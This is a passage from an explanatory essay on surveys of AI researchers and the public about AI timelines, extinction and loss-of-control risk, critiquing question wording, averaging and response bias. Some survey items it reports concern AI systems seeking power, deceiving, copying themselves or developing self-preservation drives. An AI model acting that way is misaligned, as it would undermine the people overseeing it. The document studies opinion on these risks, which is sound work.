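Each respondent's forecast for an AI milestone consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half get three numbers of years and estimate the probability for each. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year. They average all the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

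That date is the year by which the researchers' average probability for the milestone reaches 50%, not the year by which half of them expect it. Suppose one researcher gives a 95% chance by 2047, another gives 50% and a third gives 5%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although only one of the three gave that probability.

The choice of curve also affects the result. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. Its shape also determines the probabilities for distant years that the questions didn't cover. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers with a revised method. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post announcing the work, anyone can use Adamczewski's code to try other choices.

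### Why the same survey gives 2047 and 2116

Grace and colleagues asked respondents in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (high-level machine intelligence). Another estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

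Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they list some possible reasons. They told only the group asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have considered how slowly employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

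The answer format had a large effect on the forecasts. People who filled in years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers give the two equal weight.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
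| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from the fourth survey, which Grace's team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

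The trend in the table is more reliable than any of the dates. The team asked almost the same questions in the same mix of formats each time, so although the wording could make a date early or late, it can't easily explain why every date moved earlier. For comparison, the date for tasks had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

The newest answers were 21 months old when they were published. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 online poll of 103 published AI researchers, 22% of whom thought that AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than either of Grace's definitions.

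These dates are for capability, not takeover, but some other questions in the 2023 survey bear more directly on takeover. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. Most respondents therefore expected people to have some time to react. Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

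### The questions about extinction and loss of control

In 2023, each respondent answered one of three questions about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the survey's wording for the cause in each question.

| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
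| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of 10% or more. The highest share must be for the question about loss of control, since only that question had a median of 10%.

The loss-of-control question is also the closest of the three to machine takeover, but its result is hard to interpret. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the second row of the table should be no higher than the first. It is 3.2 percentage points higher. That difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Mentioning loss of control may have given respondents a reason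 for disaster that they hadn't thought of, as mentioning the invasion of Poland did for the analysts in 1982. Some may also have read the question as asking what would happen if humans had already lost control.

The means are two to three times the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, close to the real figures in the first row. The two highest answers account for almost three quarters of the mean. If both had been 20%, the mean would be 8.4% and the median would still be 5%.

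The median therefore describes a typical researcher's view fairly well. A government that thought each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the reason Bates's critics gave. But that assumption is generous, because some of the extreme answers may be careless.

Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey, the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. With the three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion because people tend to answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone gives an answer between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents give 10% or more and then jumps, so a fairly small number of people changing their minds can double it.

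A more serious worry about round numbers is that people write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", which could be one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute got vastly lower answers from the public by asking for odds and giving examples of rare events. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. It would also be strange for 5% to mean almost nothing when many other respondents gave 10% or 50%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across other rare risks, gave numbers that were similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who hadn't. These are good reasons to think that most respondents didn't mean one in a million, but they don't show that people who wrote 5% would reject 1%.

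Another question in the 2023 survey suggests that the format does affect answers. Grace and colleagues asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, well below 16.2%, even though the category is broader and people had to assume that the technology arrives. This looks like the effect that Tversky and Koehler found with causes of death, except that the question also spelled out good outcomes.

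### Who answers, and who doesn't

A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted that the respondents were typical. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem. In the fourth survey, about one in ten of those invited replied, and 51% of the answers were 10% or more. The share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, to about 95%, if they would all have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is at all likely, but we need some evidence about the people who didn't reply to estimate where the true share lies.

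AI Impacts has some evidence, mostly from its 2023 survey, on whether the people who replied differ from those who didn't. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that few people quit because of the subject. Women and people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply. The women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. The people educated in Asia expected AI sooner and gave a higher median risk, so their underrepresentation would make the results understate the risk and overstate the time until AI arrives.

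The best evidence on whether self-selection skewed the median comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI risk, and their median was also 5%, so worried volunteers can't be the reason for that figure. However, their answers are also the least informed, because a researcher who can't remember ever thinking about a subject has little basis for a forecast about it.

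The sample probably also has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio notes that these companies publish less and less at the venues where Grace's team finds people to survey. Their researchers know more about recent progress but also have money at stake, so it isn't clear which way their answers would move the result.

Other surveys seem to show much less worry. Portfolio mentions one of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This appears to be a 2025 study by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. Even with a perfect sample, the 3% figure would be compatible with a 5% estimate of extinction risk, because a researcher who gives that estimate can worry more about something far more likely. In AI Impacts' own fourth survey,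 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals.

### Tool or agent

These surveys show how far AI researchers disagree but not why. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He received 111 replies. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

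Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
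| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that we can switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger, and they want AGI sooner. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they put more weight on safety research.

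The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of respondents also held views from both clusters, since 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The safety researchers' answers look very different from everyone else's, but all nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

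Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. The usual argument that AI could take over depends on this idea, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

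Field suggests that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. That would help if learning the concepts makes researchers worry, but the correlation between familiarity and concern would look the same if researchers who were already worried went and read about them. The correlation could also come from how he found his respondents. A handful of people from a safety fellowship, who know all the terms and are very concerned, can create a correlation across the whole sample even if there is none among the academics.

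The correlation also can't show who is right. Most people who can explain the astrological houses probably believe in astrology more than those who can't, but that isn't evidence for astrology. On the other hand, a researcher's dismissal of an argument they haven't heard is weak evidence against it. An experiment could at least show whether learning about the arguments changes people's minds. Field took a first step by having each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and rate the statements again. But with 111 respondents, fewer than 30 people read each passage, and a few pages can cover only a little of the subject.

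### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Unlike ordinary surveys, the Delphi method lets experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing how the others answered and why. The answers and reasons are anonymous, so experts are less likely to defer to a famous colleague. They can also discover that they disagreed only because one of them had misread a definition.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* credits the study to two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with three core authors at the University of Queensland, including the paper's corresponding author.

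The panel considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over the following five years. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they claimed to know about. They did this once assuming governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming both would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the risks.

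| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or copying itself | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance even with precautions.

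These figures are much higher than the tournament's 2.13% for a global catastrophe from AI over a much longer period, but most of the difference could come from the definition. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold, and a financial loss smaller than Hurricane Katrina's would be enough. The researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, but raised it because AI-related risks such as cybercrime already cost more than that every year. A 17% chance of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals is therefore compatible with a very low chance of takeover.

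The 18 risks also shouldn't be combined into one overall probability, because a single disaster could fall into several categories. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon might count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of reckless competition. Treating the risks as independent would ignore this overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would come out at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the overall chance and warn readers not to infer it.

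The answer format may have raised the probabilities given to catastrophe, because listing it as one of five levels makes it easy to put a good number of points there. Someone with no idea what to expect, who spread the points evenly over the levels, would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages in the table. An even spread would also give an average severity of 3, whereas the experts' average was about 3.5 for the worst risks, so they weren't simply spreading their points evenly.

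Selection is a bigger concern here than in the AI Impacts surveys. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 direct invitations, which brought in 163 of the participants. The others seem to have come through professional networks and a public form that allowed self-nomination. Participants needed experience in AI governance or risk, or several publications on it, and few people choose that work if they think the risks are trivial. Each expert rated only the risks in their own area. The researchers acknowledge all of this and point out that their figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. That isn't very reassuring, since a 20% estimate would also be within an order of magnitude if the platforms gave 2%.

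### Whether building AI helps people forecast it

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their answers differ too widely for many to be close to the truth. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Saeri and colleagues also chose specialists, because they doubted general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart.

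The tournament gives them some support, because later progress in AI surprised its experts less than it surprised the superforecasters.

Takeover depends on much more than technical progress. An AI researcher may be a good judge of whether a training method produces systems that seek power, but technical expertise gives no obvious advantage in predicting whether a government would shut such a system down or an army could defeat it. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about those later steps. When a survey asks for one overall probability, we can't separate researchers' technical judgments from their political and military ones and give the technical ones more weight.

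AI Impacts defends the survey partly for reasons that hold even if the forecasts are inaccurate. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show this is false. Like Carlsmith, the organisation thinks governments have to act on guesses, and it would rather they heard guesses from people who know the technology. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful analysis.

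The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, others considered it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. If the survey had accepted only percentages, that last group would have had to make one up or leave the question blank.

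## Surveys of the public and the effect of wording

Most people have thought far less about machine takeover than AI researchers have, and pollsters usually ask them to pick a phrase rather than give a probability. Few polls ask about takeover. They ask about extinction or human survival, which leaves out a takeover that people live through. In a YouGov poll (2026), 57% of Americans were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", the item closest to takeover, while only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. People may fear losing control more than dying out, but a decline of oversight also covers much milder things, such as a bank letting software refuse loans.

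### Four questions that sound alike

Polls on this subject measure at least four things: worry, belief that a disaster is possible, a numerical probability and an expected date.

YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. This question measures worry, and people can worry about things they think improbable. For example, a patient with a 2% chance of dying in an operation may be very worried. Someone who is sure that AI will end humanity in a thousand years may also not be worried.

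In a poll commissioned by the news site Politico, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026 how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A Russian news report on the same poll, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. So 78% thought it at least possible that AI would destroy humanity, but fewer than a quarter of them thought it nearly certain.

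Researchers less often ask the public for a number. In a survey attached to the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%.

Pollsters seldom ask for a date and usually ask about a fixed point in the future instead. YouGov's April 2026 poll, for example, asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in a decade. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than people, and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For running a business, the figures were 12% and 14%. As a group, the respondents expected very little change over the decade. If pollsters asked for a year, people who think the event will never happen would have none to give, and the median would depend on whether the pollster counted them.

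These percentages can't be compared. For example, if everybody in a country gave extinction from AI a 10% chance, a poll asking whether extinction is possible would get 100%. One asking whether it is more likely than not would get 0%, and one asking for a probability would get a median of 10%. The first two figures are shares of people, and the third is a probability. Reading "27% of voters think extinction is likely" as a 27% chance of extinction repeats the mistake the Forecasting Research Institute made with its expert panel's 23%.

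### A fall and a rise in worry

Comparable long-term data on public opinion about AI are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes. YouGov's question about the end of the human race provides one of the few useful series. The late 2024 figure comes from a report by MarketingProfs, a marketing site, and the 2025 figures come from a YouGov article (2025).

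| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

The rise from 36% to 45% is too large to put down to chance, since two polls of about 1,100 people would rarely differ by more than five or six points if opinion hadn't changed. The last step, from 43% to 45%, could easily be chance. The newest figure is no higher than the one from 2023, when YouGov first asked the question in a poll of 20,810 adults, so fear of AI appears to have risen sharply if the series starts in late 2024 but not if it starts in 2023.

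Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found a dip at the same point in a separate series. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. This makes it more likely that the dip was real and not caused by one company's choice of panel.

The order of questions could also have affected the YouGov figures. The question was the last of three in 2023 and the last of thirty published questions in April 2026, when people reached it after answering questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether they trusted military AI with deadly force.

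### Lists, blank boxes and other countries

Most of these polls are American, but in the summer of 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When another organisation asked a similar open question in the United States and the Netherlands, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

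YouGov had given Britons a list to choose from in 2023, and 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The list can't simply have raised the share for every answer, because only 38% chose climate change from it. People picked about two items from the list but nearly always filled in all three blanks when they wrote their own answers, which should have made AI's share from the list lower.

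Limiting people to three answers can reverse a comparison between political groups. When YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 Americans a similar list, 16% chose robots or AI, with Republicans more likely to do so than Democrats (18% to 12%). Yet YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Democrats may have become more worried in the year between the polls, but many had also used one of their three choices on climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked. Rethink Priorities offers the same explanation for its finding that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI most.

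The Politico poll covered 12,407 people in six countries, but the country figures reported from it almost certainly measure support for pausing AI development. The Russian report gives them as the shares of people who see such risks: 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. The Blaze, however, gives 48% as the share of Americans who want a pause, which matches the Russian report's American figure. People may want a pause because of jobs or deepfakes, so the figures don't show how many Germans or Canadians expect a catastrophe, or whether Americans are unusual in expecting one.

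### A median of 15% and a most common answer of 1%

In an earlier survey of Americans, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. These results are compatible because 1% can be the most common answer even when most people give higher answers, as long as those are spread across many values.

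| Probability given | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The most common answer among the twenty people is 1%. In order from lowest to highest, the tenth and eleventh answers are both 15%, so the median is 15%. The mean is 27%. A journalist could accurately report any of these three figures, but each would leave readers with a different impression. "Most people say 1%" would be wrong, because three quarters of the group gave a higher number.

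Low answers also cluster at 1% if a form accepts only whole numbers, because respondents can't enter one in ten thousand or one in a million. The five people who said 1% may therefore disagree greatly without their answers showing it.

### Two percent or one in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates suggests how much the answer format can obscure people's views. The 912 graduates answered in percentages. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in "1-in-X" for each risk.

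| Median answer | In percentages | In odds, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000 and the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000, although nothing had happened in the world to justify the drops.

The institute had changed both the answer format and the list of examples. People usually see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where most fall between 5 and 95, so 1% can feel like the bottom of the scale, whereas they see odds in connection with lotteries, where one in a million is normal. The list of examples showed people very large numbers just before they gave their own, which alone could have anchored their answers. People who had already answered once may also have taken the new list as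 a hint that their first answers were too high.

Randomly assigning people to four groups would separate the first two causes. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group of each kind would see the rare events, with lightning shown to the percentage group as 0.0003%. A further group could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five, to test whether odds lower the estimates even when the examples are ordinary. The institute has started a project on how people forecast low probabilities, but the original experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, and it didn't test experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees expects them to be less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter a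 great deal, since a hundredfold fall would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.03%.

The odds are not clearly a better guide to what people believe than the percentages, because 1 in 15 million is hard to defend as an estimate. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is about 1 in 1.3 million over 78 years. To think that the total risk of extinction is 1 in 15 million, a person would have to be more than 90% sure that humanity would survive such an impact, and also think that nuclear war, pandemics and AI add almost nothing. Few respondents can have meant that. They probably meant "very unlikely" both when they gave odds and when they gave percentages, and picked a number that seemed to express it on the scale in front of them.

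The median estimate for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both formats, at 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. This suggests, very roughly, that people had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers even though they had no stable idea of how large any of them are.

### Answers made up on the spot

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for opinions that people form only because somebody asked. He had found that many Americans who answered the same policy questions every two years switched sides as if at random. In a later experiment, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law that the researchers had invented.

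Repeated polls can give a steady result even when respondents have no real opinion, a problem known as non-attitudes. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, each poll would find the country split roughly in half. Pollsters could detect this only by asking the same people again, and most polls draw a new sample each time.

Polls can also appear to contradict each other. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). Six months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually. The two figures add up to 115%, although the outcomes are mutually exclusive. Some people may have changed their minds, and somebody who thinks the question is a toss-up could call both outcomes somewhat likely. But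 people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially if they hold no firm view.

People can also sincerely hold an opinion without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters expected extinction but left AI off that list. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI. So perhaps a third of the people who put AI among their top issues expect extinction, though rounding makes this estimate very rough, and that is hardly more than among voters in general. If the 27% held this belief the way they hold everyday practical beliefs, one would expect a much closer connection between expecting extinction and naming AI as a top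 issue. Some may feel that politicians can't do anything about extinction, or may not expect it in their lifetimes. The magazine that ran the poll thinks that opinion on AI is still forming.

Pollsters can reduce made-up answers by letting people say that they don't know, but this changes the results. In April 2026, 45% of YouGov's respondents were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 18% were not sure. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and only about 2% gave no answer. If YouGov's unsure respondents had divided in the same way as everyone else, 54% would have been concerned. The lack of a "not sure" option in the Quinnipiac poll may therefore explain about a third of the 28-point gap. The rest could reflect five months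 of news or the difference in wording, since "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end".

Many more people say they don't know when a survey offers that as an answer. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people leading AI development represented the respondent's interests, and 46% chose the listed answer "don't know enough", down from 54% a year earlier. When asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 13% gave no opinion, but they had to volunteer that they didn't know. The questions also differ in difficulty, so the gap may not be due to the answer options alone.

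Leaving out the unsure respondents can also mislead. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. YouGov's April poll, which asked about future effects and offered a neutral option, found 46% negative and 31% positive, with only 8% unsure. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than three to one in the first poll and by about three to two in the second. People who were less sure seem to have been more favourable to AI, though asking about future rather than present effects may also have made a difference.

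In June 2025 Gallup gave people a forced choice between two descriptions of AI, which KCMO Talk Radio's *US Divided Over AI Implications* (2025) quotes in full. In one, AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements". In the other, it is very different from what came before and "threatens to harm humans and society". Each description was chosen by 49%. Neither description fit people who think AI is unlike any earlier technology and will do enormous good, or people who think it is ordinary and harmful.

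### Knowledge, films and news

People who say they know more about AI seem to be more worried about it. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Age could explain part of this link between self-reported knowledge and worry. In the August 2025 poll, 34% of people under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over, and the younger group was also nearly twice as likely to list AI as a cause of extinction.

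Work experience gives a slightly more objective measure. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans. They were more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), and fewer were undecided. People with experience in the industry therefore seem more likely to have an opinion, but experience doesn't seem to have pushed them towards a particular one.

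That 41% is lower than the 45% who were concerned about AI in April 2026, even though AI is itself a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also bring a specific danger to mind, as naming causes of death did in Tversky and Koehler's experiments.

Films are an obvious source of such images. YouGov's list of causes of extinction combines AI and "robots" in a single option, and also includes a zombie apocalypse (3%) and an alien invasion (2%). Someone who chooses the AI option may be thinking of killer androids rather than software that gradually takes over the work of governments. Fiction could raise the numbers by making takeover easy to picture, or lower them by making it embarrassing to mention. None of these polls measured its effect, but a pollster could do so cheaply by writing "robots" for half of the sample and "AI software" for the other half.

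The effect of news is easier to study because its timing is known. In September 2026, several AI companies called for slower development, and a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about the slowdown, but the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, which could be chance in samples of that size. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls produced much more dramatic headlines that month, but neither repeated an extinction question asked before the news.

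People can also react to an event much more strongly than they told pollsters they would. Jain gives the example of abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 after the Supreme Court did so. He expects opinion on AI to move in the same way if people see its dangers in their own lives.

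## The public, experts and skilled forecasters on the same questions

Polls of the public and surveys of AI researchers use different questions, so they can't show how far the two groups disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to make that comparison possible. AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions in the same few weeks, and most questions have rules for settling them later.

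### Who answers, and how the institute found them

The institute began the surveys in June 2025 and plans to run one roughly every month for at least three years, each with five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for experts whom governments would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff at companies that build leading models. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Fewer people take part in any one survey. The second had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

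The institute first recruited its public sample by inviting about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies through an online platform, so the sample isn't a random draw from the population. Too few of those who joined were Republicans over 50 or people whose education ended with high school, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the United States on age, gender, race, income, education and party. For example, answers from a group that makes up 20% of the country but 10% of the sample count double.

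Weighting can correct only for the traits it includes. People who agree to spend half an hour a month forecasting AI for $8 may be more interested in the subject, or more comfortable with percentages, than others of the same age, income and party.

The institute weighted the experts' answers too. Of the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, but giving those with ties less weight hardly changed the results. Differences in effort are harder to adjust for. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

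### Slower progress and fewer accidents

For 68 forecasts from those surveys, it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant faster progress in AI. The public predicted slower progress than the experts in 71% of them and faster progress in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. The table combines some of these results with others from 2026. All the rows give medians except the last, which gives a share of people.

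| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
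| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| People who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters are often close to the experts, but they expected even fewer trips in self-driving cars than the public did.

The medians also make the groups look more separate than they are. Murphy and colleagues use a statistic called Cliff's delta. If h is the chance that a randomly chosen expert predicts more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, and l is the chance that the expert predicts less, then

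δ = h − l.

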